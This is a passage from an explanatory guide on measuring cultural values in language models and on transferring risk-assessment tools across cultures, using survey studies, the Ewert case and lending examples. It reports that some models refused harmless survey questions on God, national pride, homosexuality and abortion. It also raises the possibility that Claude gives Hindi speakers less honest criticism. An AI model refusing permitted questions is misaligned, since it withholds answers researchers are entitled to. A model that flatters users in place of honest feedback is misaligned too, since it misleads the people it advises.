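4. During training, a small model (Qwen2.5 3B) writes several answers to a question. GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with the country's norms on the nearest topic and awards +1 if it supports at least one, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or unrelated.
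5. The training program makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If four answers score +1, +1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25, so it discourages the evasive answer as well as the contradictory one.

The researchers tested the model on the World Values Survey, on a questionnaire that produces Hofstede scores, and on recognising hateful or offensive posts in each country's language. These are averages over the nine countries for models trained on all of them together:

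| | Similarity to survey answers (higher is better) | Distance from Hofstede scores (lower is better) | Recognising harmful posts, F1 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers produced most of the improvement on the two questionnaires. The survey result is the least surprising, since the norms came from the same survey. The harmful posts are better evidence because they are a different task, and nearly all the gain on them came from the rewards. However, that gain was uneven, with China's score rising from 35 to 62 and Bangladesh's falling slightly. The base model dates from 2024, and the study includes no newer or larger one.

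The reward favours stereotypes. If 55 per cent of Iraqis held one view and 45 per cent the opposite, only the majority's view would become a norm, and an answer that reported both views could lose a point for contradicting that norm. The model's similarity to the survey can still rise, because always giving the majority's answer may be closer to the real spread of opinion than the original model's answers were.

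In one of the study's examples, the question was whether someone who has cut off their family completely should still pay for a parent's care home or funeral. The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning gave a long answer that acknowledged the conflict. The CultureRL model answered yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage because the answer is decisive and fits the country's norms, though an Iraqi who left home to escape a violent father might disagree.

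### Choosing a method

| Method | Suitable when | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and rules | A few known attributes drive the decision, and the modeller wants to change one and see what happens | Characters must hold open-ended conversations |
| Personas from labels | She wants draft dialogue, or ideas about what might matter | She needs the spread of opinion or the behaviour of individuals |
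| Personas from interviews or survey answers | She has material from the people themselves that bears on the decision | The decision is far from anything they discussed |
| Fine-tuning | Many users come from one well-documented population, and she has its full range of answers | The group is small or divided, or a critic must be able to trace each decision |

The modeller can use different methods for different parts of the council model. She can calculate each young man's weight from his answers about how much a day's work in town would have to pay, which preserves the differences between the men. A language model can then write what the men say to the elder, while a rule that anybody can inspect determines who stays.

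## Testing whether the attribute is really in the model

A simulated village can match the attendance at every past council for the wrong reason. Its young men might attend because they respect the elder, for example, when the real young men attend because they fear his fine. Similarly, a language model can answer a questionnaire as a villager would, but advise a young man who has quarrelled with his father as a Californian would. A test must detect both kinds of failure.

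### Why nobody had certified a social model

The US military checks a simulation in three stages. Verification establishes that the program does what its designers intended, validation compares its results with the real world, and accreditation is a sponsor's approval for a particular use. In its 2008 report, the National Research Council judged that it was "difficult if not impossible" to carry out these checks on models of human behaviour with the rigour engineers apply to models of physical systems. Its committee knew of many accredited models of physical systems but none of human or organisational behaviour, though it acknowledged that the newer models might not have completed the paperwork yet.

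Modellers can test a simulation of a weapon hitting a tank by firing the real weapon at a tank, but they cannot rerun an insurgency with one condition changed. They can only compare a simulated insurgency with past events, which are often the events they built the model from. It is also harder to verify that the program matches the theory, because in many social simulations the program is the only complete statement of the theory. A physical model's equations exist on paper, so a reviewer can compare the program with them. People may also change their behaviour in response to a published forecast.

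The committee proposed validating each model for one stated use. *Common Challenges in IOS Modeling* (individual, organizational, and societal modeling), another chapter of the committee's National Academies report, illustrates this with a corn farmer deciding whether to fertilise his field. If the government refunds the whole cost of fertiliser, fertilising pays whether or not it rains, so a model that forecasts rain badly will still lead him to the right decision. An excellent rain forecast would not be enough on its own for him to decide.

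The chapter's harder example is a commander who wants to occupy ground around a village with as few casualties as possible. A table lists five options, from staying away to arriving with food and medicine, and gives the predicted result of each depending on whether the mayor is hostile and whether there is a resistance cell. One entry reads "Do not know", which is more useful to a commander than a guess. A reviewer can check whether the table includes every option (it does not distinguish between entering at dawn and at night), whether it covers every situation (it leaves out a friendly mayor in a village with a resistance cell), and whether each predicted result is believable.

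This kind of review can find gaps, but it can't show that the predicted results are right. The farmer has many seasons of rain and yields to learn from, but nobody enters the same village 50 times, so the predictions remain somebody's judgement. A modeller should also write down her model's purpose before the test, because otherwise she could wait to see what it does well and declare that to be its purpose. A model intended for every purpose can't be tested in this way. The Pentagon spent seven years and $1.8 billion on JSIMS, a single simulation meant to serve training, planning and analysis across the armed forces, before it went back to smaller models.

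The committee also wanted models to give a range of outcomes, each with a probability. Its example is a man with a 60 per cent chance of doing one thing, a 10 per cent chance of doing each of two others, and a 20 per cent chance of doing something the model doesn't cover. The committee thought a model's value lay in how much it reduced uncertainty, even if its forecasts were far from perfect.

Forecasts of this kind can be tested on meetings that the modeller didn't use to set the weights. Suppose the council model gives a range for each meeting that should contain the true attendance nine times in ten, and she has records of ten held-back meetings. If attendance falls inside the range at only six of them, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because correct ranges would contain the attendance at six or fewer meetings only about 1 per cent of the time. A range of 0 to 100 men would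 never fail, so she also has to check whether the ranges are narrower than anyone could give without a model, using a forecast such as "about as many as last time". The most useful meetings to hold back are those where something changed, for example when the elder was ill and nobody collected the fines.

The committee also recommended showing the model to several kinds of expert and comparing it with other models of the same problem. It warned that joining two validated models does not produce a validated one, so if the modeller connects her model of the council to somebody else's model of wages in town, she has to test the combined model too.

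### The Western lean of language models

Language models are easier to test than groups of people because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, final version 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues put the ten questions behind the World Values Survey's map to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as somebody from a particular country brought them closer to that country's real answers in 71 to 81 per cent of cases, but didn't help in the other 19 to 29 per cent.

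Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models developed in the United States, France and China, including AceGPT, which Saudi and Chinese developers built for Arabic speakers. They calibrated the map with 88 countries. Two models have no position on it because they refused to answer some questions. The other ten were in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was very close to the one Tao and colleagues found.

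The lean is much clearer on the self-expression axis than on the axis from traditional to secular values. On the second axis, the ten models range from −1.72 (GPT-4o-mini) to 3.96 (Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model), and their average resembles Tao and colleagues' result partly because the extremes cancel out. Protestant European countries score high on both axes, so "Western" is a loose description of a model like GPT-4o-mini, which combines strong self-expression values with rather traditional answers.

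Tao and colleagues attributed the lean to the training text. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that this is the whole explanation, because three Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese text lean the same way. AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride. When the researchers substituted the midpoint of the scale, only as an illustration, AceGPT's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, not the Arab world. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the questionnaire, as given to models, produces some of the lean.

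They asked everything in English, however, which may be part of the reason. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in both Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese described people more as members of groups and took more account of context. Chinese developers also train on a lot of English text, so the Qwen results are weak evidence against the training-data explanation. The lean has now appeared in models from several countries, but its cause has not been established.

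### Noise and signal

A model's answer to one question also depends on chance and on the wording. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a 4 in one run and a 6 in the next. Nguyen and Ahmad ran each model ten times on the same wording with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. (They could not do this properly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, because its developer provides no way to set the seed, so its noise is probably higher than their figures suggest.) They then tried 30 wordings of the instructions, in three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), each with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person". For each model and question they calculated:

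noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over seeds + spread over wordings) / spread between models

Both spreads are standard deviations, and the spread between models uses each model's average answer. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the average answers differ between models.

In an invented example, three models rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to obey one's elders. Model A averages 5, with a spread of 0.3 over seeds and 0.9 over wordings. The other two average 4 and 6, so the spread between the three models is 1. Model A's ratio of noise to between-model spread is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1, or 1.2, so a single run can't reliably show whether it rates obedience higher or lower than the others do. Adding the two kinds of noise is cautious. If they are independent, their combined spread is √(0.3² + 0.9²), or 0.95, which lowers the ratio to 0.95, and model A just passes.

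Noise exceeded signal in 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that Nguyen and Ahmad could score, or 42 per cent. The other three pairs had no score because of refusals. These are six of the models:

| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular | Questions where noise exceeded signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
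| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

Yi-6B, a Chinese model, is the closest to Tao and colleagues' average position for the GPT models, at (3.35, 0.50), but it is also the least reliable. A single run would therefore give a researcher little basis for reporting that its values resemble those of Protestant Europe. Qwen2.5-3B is acceptable by this measure, but that doesn't show that its answers mean anything, since a model that answered 5 to every question would have no noise. Nguyen and Ahmad likewise note that their ratio checks reliability, which is necessary for validity but can't replace it.

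Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gaps between real countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Reliability also varied by question. The question closest to respect for elders asked whether more respect for authority would be good, and it was among the most reliable, with a median ratio of 0.42. The question on abortion was the least reliable, with a median ratio of 1.38.

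The lean can hold even though many single answers are unreliable, because averaging over 30 wordings removes much of the noise. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a tone that shifts ten of those wordings together. Even so, if each model had an even chance of landing on either side of the map, ten models on the same side would be a surprising coincidence. Models that share much of their training text aren't fully independent cases, though, just as neighbouring societies aren't.

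### What to compare the noise with

A weakness of the ratio is that its denominator, the spread between models, depends on which models are compared. If the other two models in the invented case averaged 2 and 8 instead of 4 and 6, the spread would be 3 and model A's ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.4, although model A hadn't changed. A researcher could make any model look reliable by comparing it with very different ones, or make a good model look unreliable by comparing it with near copies. The figure of 49 out of 117 therefore applies only to these 12 models. Most of them are small, and all but Claude Sonnet 4.6 date from 2024 or earlier.

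The right denominator depends on what is being compared. The spread between models is suitable for telling two models apart. But most people who put a model on the map want to know which country it resembles, so they need the spread between countries, which may be considerably larger. Rajesh (2026), a Princeton thesis, placed eight models and eight countries on the same map and found that the models occupied a much narrower region. If countries' answers to the question about elders had a spread of 2.4, model A's noise would be only half of that. Model A might then be impossible to distinguish from other models but still be clearly unlike Pakistanis.

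This objection does not apply to Mistral-7B, because its shift of 2.41 units is already measured against the distances between countries. A researcher could have moved the model from one region of the map to another by addressing it rudely.

Refusals also make reliability hard to measure. Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings. Counting those refusals as a constant answer would make the model look perfectly reliable, but dropping the questions would remove two of those that best distinguish countries. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can add noise. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT tended to refuse the survey's own wording, and that question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to "How important is God", the median fell to 0.95.

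A low ratio across all models can also hide one unstable model. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median was low, at 0.57, largely because four of the models always gave the highest answer. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one for 25 of the 29 other wordings. Anyone planning to use a particular model therefore needs that model's own results.

### Stability, extrapolation and steering

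In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effect of question format on models' answers with the differences between countries' answers. Across 180 opinion questions answered in 15 countries, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of one step on a four-point question. They then gave the questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the format. Listing the options from "not at all important" upwards instead of downwards, or asking for the option's text instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114.

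They also tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs of contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated the letters. Asking for reasons before the rating had a very large effect on the ratings of letters that differed in long-term orientation (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1) and almost none on those that differed in power distance (0.015). The power distance result could mean that the models have stable preferences about hierarchy, or only that they barely distinguished between the two letters.

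A model that resembles a country on one or two attributes won't necessarily resemble it on others, although people often assume it will. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into groups using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then sorted them again using fewer. With only a few dimensions, the groups matched the original ones little better than chance. This was true of the countries' real scores as well as the scores that models gave when playing those countries, so the models didn't cause the mismatch. Even if a model imitated Pakistan's individualism perfectly, that would be weak evidence that it also imitated Pakistan's respect for elders, so the modeller has to test the attribute she needs.

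To test steering, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries, using the kind of anthropological instruction that AlKhamissi's team had developed. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from real countries' answers as those countries were from one another. They were still 1.94 times as far when the prompt had been optimised by a program on half of the questions. This suggests that, on average, another country's answers are a better guide to a country's answers than those of a model told to answer as someone from that country.

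That comparison is probably too strict. A country's figure summarises many people, while each model in effect gave one person's answers. If half of a country chooses 2 and half chooses 3, the average is 2.5, and every citizen is half a step away from it. A fairer test would compare the model's distance from the Nigerian average with that of a randomly chosen Nigerian. The results also don't contradict Tao and colleagues' more encouraging ones, because an instruction that reduces a model's distance from a country from four units to three is an improvement, even if the nearest neighbouring country is only one unit away.

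In one case Khan and colleagues tested, the conclusion depended on which answers the model could choose. Mazeika and colleagues had reported in 2025 that GPT-4o placed different values on lives in different countries, based on questions that made it choose between two options. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they used a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries.

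They conclude that the unequal values may come from the method. But a model, like a person, may answer "no preference" when that option is offered and still lean one way when forced to choose. The two formats measure different things, and the more useful one is whichever is closer to what the model will have to do. A program that allocates ambulances has to choose, so forced choice is the better test for it.

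### Right averages, wrong connections

The way answers are read out of a model also affects the result. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He compared their answers with people's answers using the mean squared difference, where 0 is a perfect match. By this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069.

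Mistral's model differed from Americans by 0.022, about as much as two Western countries can differ, when it explained its reasoning first and picked its words partly at random. When it always picked the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran. Researchers have used both settings in published work, often without saying which.

Libovický also looked at how answers to different questions go together, which averages can't show. Suppose half of the village's young men agree that elders should settle disputes, half agree that sons should live near their fathers, and they are the same men. A simulation could have half agreeing with each statement but with no connection between the two:

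| | Real men | Simulated men |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that elders should settle disputes | 50% | 50% |
| Agree that sons should live near their fathers | 50% | 50% |
| Agree with both | 50% | 25% |

If only the men who hold both views come to the council, the simulation will predict half the actual attendance, even though it passes any test that checks each question separately.

To detect this, Libovický calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across repeated runs for the models, and measured how far apart the two sets of correlations were. Pairs of countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95, while the Mistral model differed from Americans by 1.62 in the same set-up where its averages looked so American. Its answers were too strongly correlated with one another, as if the model had adopted one type of person in each run and made every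 answer fit. Some of this distance could be chance, because correlations from a few dozen runs are imprecise. With 50 runs, two unrelated answers will typically show a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. Modellers who simulate individuals should still run this check, because they need to know which attributes occur together in the same person.

### Names, wording and culture

Testing models with stories instead of survey questions is closer to how people use them, but stories also contain clues that have little to do with values. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models about 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. Some were one-word completions, and the rest were stories and news reports. A language model picked out cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving, a croissant, an abacus or a character called Grandma Li,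 from the longer texts and scored how relevant each was to the three cultural settings. In every combination of language and type of text, the markers were rated most relevant to the setting that matched the language.

That looks like cultural knowledge. But Feng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to guess which language each marker had come from, and removed the obvious clues:

| What the classifier saw | Correct guesses | Share of the possible improvement over chance |
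|---|---|---|
| The original marker | 99.1% | 99% |
| Its English translation | 72.1% | 58% |
| The translation, with names replaced | 55.8% | 34% |
| Nothing (guessing among three languages) | 33.3% | 0% |

Language and names accounted for roughly two-thirds of what made the markers recognisable. The remaining third isn't necessarily deep, since it can include obvious markers such as croissants. But replacing names probably also removes some real cultural content, because setting a story in a particular temple can show knowledge of what happens there. The final figure is best read as a rough estimate of what remains without the easiest clues.

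The program found culturally specific markers that met its criteria in only 6.6 per cent of the stories and news reports. It may have missed some, because human raters checked only the markers it found.

The same study shows how much a result can depend on the task. Its measure of gender stereotyping is 1 if a model always gives an occupation its stereotypical gender and 0 if it favours neither gender. In English, models scored 0.5 to 0.8 when completing a sentence about a job, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories, and about 0 in news reports. None of these scores is a model's "true" level of stereotyping. The news score is the relevant one for a newspaper publisher, and the sentence-completion score for a company that sorts people into job categories.

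The village modeller could use the same approach for respect. She would ask the model for stories in Pashto and in English about a son who wants to leave for the city, then translate the Pashto ones and replace the names. Readers would write down the moral of each story without knowing which language it was written in. If they find more obedience in the Pashto stories, the difference comes from the plots, since the names were replaced.

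### Measuring values in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have studied how the model behaves outside tests. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) listed 3,307 values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed in hundreds of thousands of conversations. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reduced the list to 339 values and applied it to 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The conversations were drawn equally from three newer models and 20 languages. Claude itself marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, then looked for values that tended to appear together.

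This produced four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. Claude's responses showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

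The differences between models are modest. Sonnet 4.6 leans towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24, a gap of 0.38. If each model's conversation scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen conversation with Sonnet is more deferential than one with Opus about 61 per cent of the time. All four axes together account for 15 per cent of the variation. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* also stresses this limit. "Deference" here means going along with what the user wants, so the village modeller can't use the figure for respect towards elders.

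This method's great strength is that it measures how the model behaves in real use. Its main weakness is that Claude does the marking. Anthropic's description of warmth in Hindi and Arabic includes polite language. If Claude marks a routine polite form, such as the respectful Hindi word for "you", as warmth, Hindi will score higher even when the advice is identical. Translating a sample of the conversations into English and marking them again, as Feng and colleagues did with their markers, would show how much of the difference remains. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the conversations.

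Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them users would want. More warmth in Hindi could be good manners, or it could mean Hindi speakers get less honest criticism.

### Benchmarks and tests designed with the community

Most tests of cultural knowledge are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Many use multiple choice, which is quick to mark but can be very easy to answer. Almost anyone can work out what an Igbo host in Nigeria traditionally offers a guest if the options are kola nuts, sushi, haggis and croissants. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models with both multiple-choice and open questions, and mainly found a gap between recognising the right answer and producing one. The language of the question mattered too. AfriqueQwen 14B's score fell by about 25 percentage points from 99.5 per cent on the multiple-choice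 questions. The test also separates two Igbo areas, Imo and Ebonyi, so it can show when a model wrongly applies the customs of one to the other.

Adding more facts to a test doesn't necessarily make it better. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study of whether eight models reproduce the patterns of similarity and difference among 170 countries in nine areas of culture, such as which countries share ingredients and ways of cooking. A model can know every national dish and still get these patterns wrong. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultural Authenticity* that tests usually check whether a model's account of a culture is accurate and varied, but not whether it emphasises what people in that culture consider important. For example, a description of the village with nine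 sentences about food and one about the council may contain no errors but still seem odd to the villagers.

Benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because developers train new models on web pages that may include the questions and answers. When people in a village disagree about a question, a benchmark that accepts only one answer counts the others as mistakes.

The modeller can avoid many of these problems by having villagers write the test. She asks them for real dilemmas, such as a father who falls ill in the week a son is due to start a job, and collects advice from several villagers on each one. She then changes one detail at a time. In these invented results, the detail is who asks the young man to stay at home:

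| Who asks | Villagers who say he should stay | Model's answers that say he should stay |
|---|---|---|
| His grandfather | 75% | 76% |
| A cousin of his own age | 30% | 74% |

The second row shows that the model hardly distinguishes an elder from a cousin, so its recommendation to stay doesn't come from respect for age. The model would look excellent from the first row alone.

The modeller can also show villagers 40 unlabelled pairs of answers, each with one from a neighbour and one from the model, and ask them to pick out the model's. By guessing, they would get about 20 right, and they would get 27 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. If they do get 27 right, the modeller should conclude that they can tell the difference, and ask them how. Their reasons ("nobody here would say that to his uncle") are likely to be more useful than the score.

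### A checklist, in order

1. Write down the decision that the model will support and how wrong it may be before the decision changes. Do this before looking at any results.
2. Set aside test material that played no part in building the model, including some cases where a fine, a wage or some other circumstance changed. A model trained on World Values Survey answers needs a test from somewhere else.
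3. Set the attribute to its extremes. If worshipping elders and despising them lead to the same behaviour, stop here.
4. For a language model, repeat each question with at least ten seeds and 30 wordings, in the language people will use. Vary the tone and the order of the options, and count refusals separately.
5. Compare the resulting noise with the smallest difference that matters for the decision, such as the gap between two villages or two countries. Drop or rewrite questions where the noise is larger.
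6. Compare the whole spread of answers with real people's, and the correlations between answers, as well as the averages.
7. Change who is asking, or another detail that should matter, and check that the answers change as real people's do. Then change one that shouldn't matter, such as a character's name, and check that they don't.
8. Have people from the group judge open-ended answers without knowing which came from the model.
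9. Compare the model with a cheap alternative, such as last year's attendance or a neighbouring country's survey results. If it does no better, use the alternative.
10. Publish the ranges, the settings and the failures with the result, and run the tests again whenever the developer updates the model.

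## Applying a model to people from another culture

A model that passes these tests works for the people who took part in them. Anyone who applies it to other people assumes that they resemble the original participants in every respect that affects the result. Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment* states this assumption for the scales that prisons use to predict reoffending. Differences between prisoners matter only if they change how accurately the scale predicts, which a modeller can check.

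### How a transfer fails

Suppose a lender in the farming village uses a model to flag young men who are unlikely to repay a loan, then opens an office in the next valley. The model can go wrong there in three ways.

The same input can mean different things in different cultures. For example, in the culture where a model was built, a man who has borrowed from several relatives is usually in financial trouble. In a neighboring culture, relatives lend each other small sums all year to stay on good terms, so such loans are no guide to a man's finances. Survey researchers check for this problem when they test for measurement invariance.

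The link between an input and the outcome can differ between cultures. Where the model was built, for example, men with many brothers repay loans more often because their brothers help. In the next valley, brothers can claim a share of any cash a man has, so men with many brothers repay less often. "Brother" means the same thing in both places, but in the next valley the model adds points for brothers when it should subtract them.

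The outcome can also be rarer or more common in the new culture. If the next valley has better harvests, fewer men there default on their loans. The model may still rank the men correctly, but its estimates of their risk will be too high.

Even modest changes do a lot of damage when the outcome is uncommon. At home, 100 of every 1,000 borrowers fail to repay, a base rate of 10 per cent. The model flags 80 of those 100 (a sensitivity of 80 per cent) and correctly clears 810 of the 900 who do repay (a specificity of 90 per cent). It flags the other 90 by mistake, so 80 of its 170 flags, or 47 per cent, are right. In the next valley, suppose the loans between relatives mislead the model and its specificity falls to 75 per cent. It then flags 225 reliable men by mistake, and only 80 of its 305 flags, or 26 per cent, are right. The table adds what happens if default is half as common:

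| | Base rate | Specificity | Men flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged men who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home village | 10% | 90% | 170 | 47% |
| An input misleads | 10% | 75% | 305 | 26% |
| Default is rarer | 5% | 90% | 135 | 30% |
| Both | 5% | 75% | 278 | 14% |

The lender won't notice any of this in his accounts, because they can't show whether the men he turned down would have repaid. To find out, he would have to lend to some flagged men.

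He also needs to know how the model fails, because each kind of failure needs a different fix. If default is only rarer, he can adjust the model's percentages and keep the rest. If having brothers has the opposite effect, he has to estimate the weights again from local borrowers. If loans between relatives mean something else, he needs to ask a different question.

### Ewert v. Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada considered a dispute over this kind of transfer in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences and had spent over 30 years in federal custody. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. To use such a tool, an assessor typically scores a fixed list of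 items and adds up the points. The results were one factor in decisions about Ewert's security level, parole and requests for escorted absences.

Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert, thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people, but he couldn't say whether the effect was slight or severe. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight. The Correctional Service had known about the concern since 2000 and had done no research to settle it.

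There was so little evidence either way that the outcome depended on what each side had to prove. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven judges to two. The law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate, and the majority held that the service broke that law by using the tools for years without checking a credible concern about them.

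The Supreme Court of Canada did not find that the tools exaggerate Indigenous prisoners' risk, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The two dissenting judges thought the law required only that the scores be recorded accurately, and that a prisoner should challenge the particular decisions made with them. Ewert won, but he would still have had to challenge any decision about him to change it, according to a plain-language summary by the court's staff.

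Imperfect tools may still be worth keeping, because research has generally found them more accurate than unaided professional judgement. Abandoning them could leave decisions about prisoners to officers' impressions, which nobody had validated for Indigenous prisoners either.

### What the validation studies found

In *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, Lee, Hanson and Blais responded to the judgment with data on 653 Indigenous and 1,560 White men who had committed sexual crimes and whom the authorities considered high-risk. One of the two tools they examined, Static-99R, is a revised version of a tool that Ewert had challenged. Its ten items include age at release and earlier sexual offences. Hanson helped develop it but receives no royalties from it.

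Lee and colleagues checked discrimination, which is how well the scores separate men who reoffend from men who don't, and calibration, which is whether the predicted rates of reoffending match the real ones. They measured discrimination by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen man who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen man who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Static-99R's AUC was 0.61 for Indigenous men and 0.70 for White men over five years, and 0.66 and 0.72 over ten years. Lee and colleagues describe the accuracy as similar for the two groups, which fits the ten-year figures better than the five-year ones.

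Calibration produced a surprise. Among men with a score of 2, 10.2 per cent of the Indigenous men and 5.7 per cent of the White men committed another sexual offence within five years, according to the equations that Lee and colleagues fitted. The same equations give the rates at higher scores:

| Static-99R score | Indigenous men who reoffend within five years | White men who reoffend within five years |
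|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | 17% | 13% |
| 8 | 26% | 28% |

A prison that applied the White men's rates to everybody would underestimate the risk for Indigenous men with low scores and estimate it about correctly for those with high scores. Ewert had feared that their risk would be overestimated. However, the gap at a score of 2 was much smaller over ten years (12.0 against 9.7 per cent). Policing may also explain some of the gap. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that police are more likely to arrest Indigenous people, and a group that police watch more closely will have more of its offences on record.

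The scores distinguish men who reoffend from those who don't less well among Indigenous men than among White men, partly because the tool adjusts every man's score for his age. Younger White men were more likely to reoffend than older White men (the AUC for age alone was 0.62), but age made almost no difference among Indigenous men (0.51).

In *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools*, Giguère, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) tested two tools from Quebec's prison and probation system. They checked whether Indigenous and non-Indigenous men with the same overall level of risk were equally likely to get a point on each item. In the newer tool, 13 of 24 items failed this test. The largest difference was on whether a man had ever abused alcohol, where Indigenous men had about 3.7 times the odds of getting a point. Giguère and colleagues connect this to the effects of colonial policy on families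 and health, which an assessor might mistake for a criminal tendency.

Yet the total scores still predicted reoffending. The newer tool's AUC was 0.72 for Indigenous men and 0.77 for others, and the older tool's was 0.70 and 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that some of the distortion cancelled out in the total, since Indigenous men were more likely to get points for alcohol but less likely to get them for impulsiveness or criminal values. But an AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people within a group, not whether a score of 20 carries the same risk in both groups. Giguère and colleagues recommend adapting the tools and adding clinical assessments that take Indigenous people's history into account.

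The judgment interprets a law about Canadian prisons and doesn't bind chatbot sellers, but its reasoning applies well to AI because the organisation that deploys a model can test it far more easily than the people affected can. Testing a language model is harder, though. Giguère and colleagues could examine every item because the list was fixed, whereas any word in a page of text can affect a language model's output. Prisons also eventually find out who reoffends, but nobody records whether a chatbot's advice about a family quarrel was right, so people who know the culture have to judge it.

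### Banning a use instead of testing it

The EU's AI Act went further than the Canadian court in one area by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and schools. *Recital 44*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives the reasons. Emotional expression varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person, so such systems have limited reliability and may not work for people whose data wasn't used to build them. Employers and schools also have power over the people they would be watching.

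According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban exempts medical and safety uses, and other emotion recognition systems are legal but count as high-risk. The ban also doesn't appear to cover systems that infer intentions rather than emotions. Software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of her emails seems to fall outside it too, since wording isn't biometric data.

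Cultural variation is probably the weakest of the stated reasons. People in different countries broadly agree on what expressions mean, but a person's face is a poor guide to their feelings, so testing a system in every member state wouldn't stop it from misreading many individuals. Even if better sensors solved that problem too, the argument about power would remain. It would arguably get stronger, because a worker has more to fear from a manager who can read her feelings correctly.

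### Suggestions that fit somebody else

When someone in a new country uses a writing assistant, its model is being applied to a person from another culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants in each country, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

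The first festival suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. This resembles the lender's mistake about how often borrowers default. Christmas is a sensible guess for an American who has typed "My favourite festival is", but a poor one for most Indians. GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text contained some Indian context, so the fault lay mainly in its suggestions before that context appeared.

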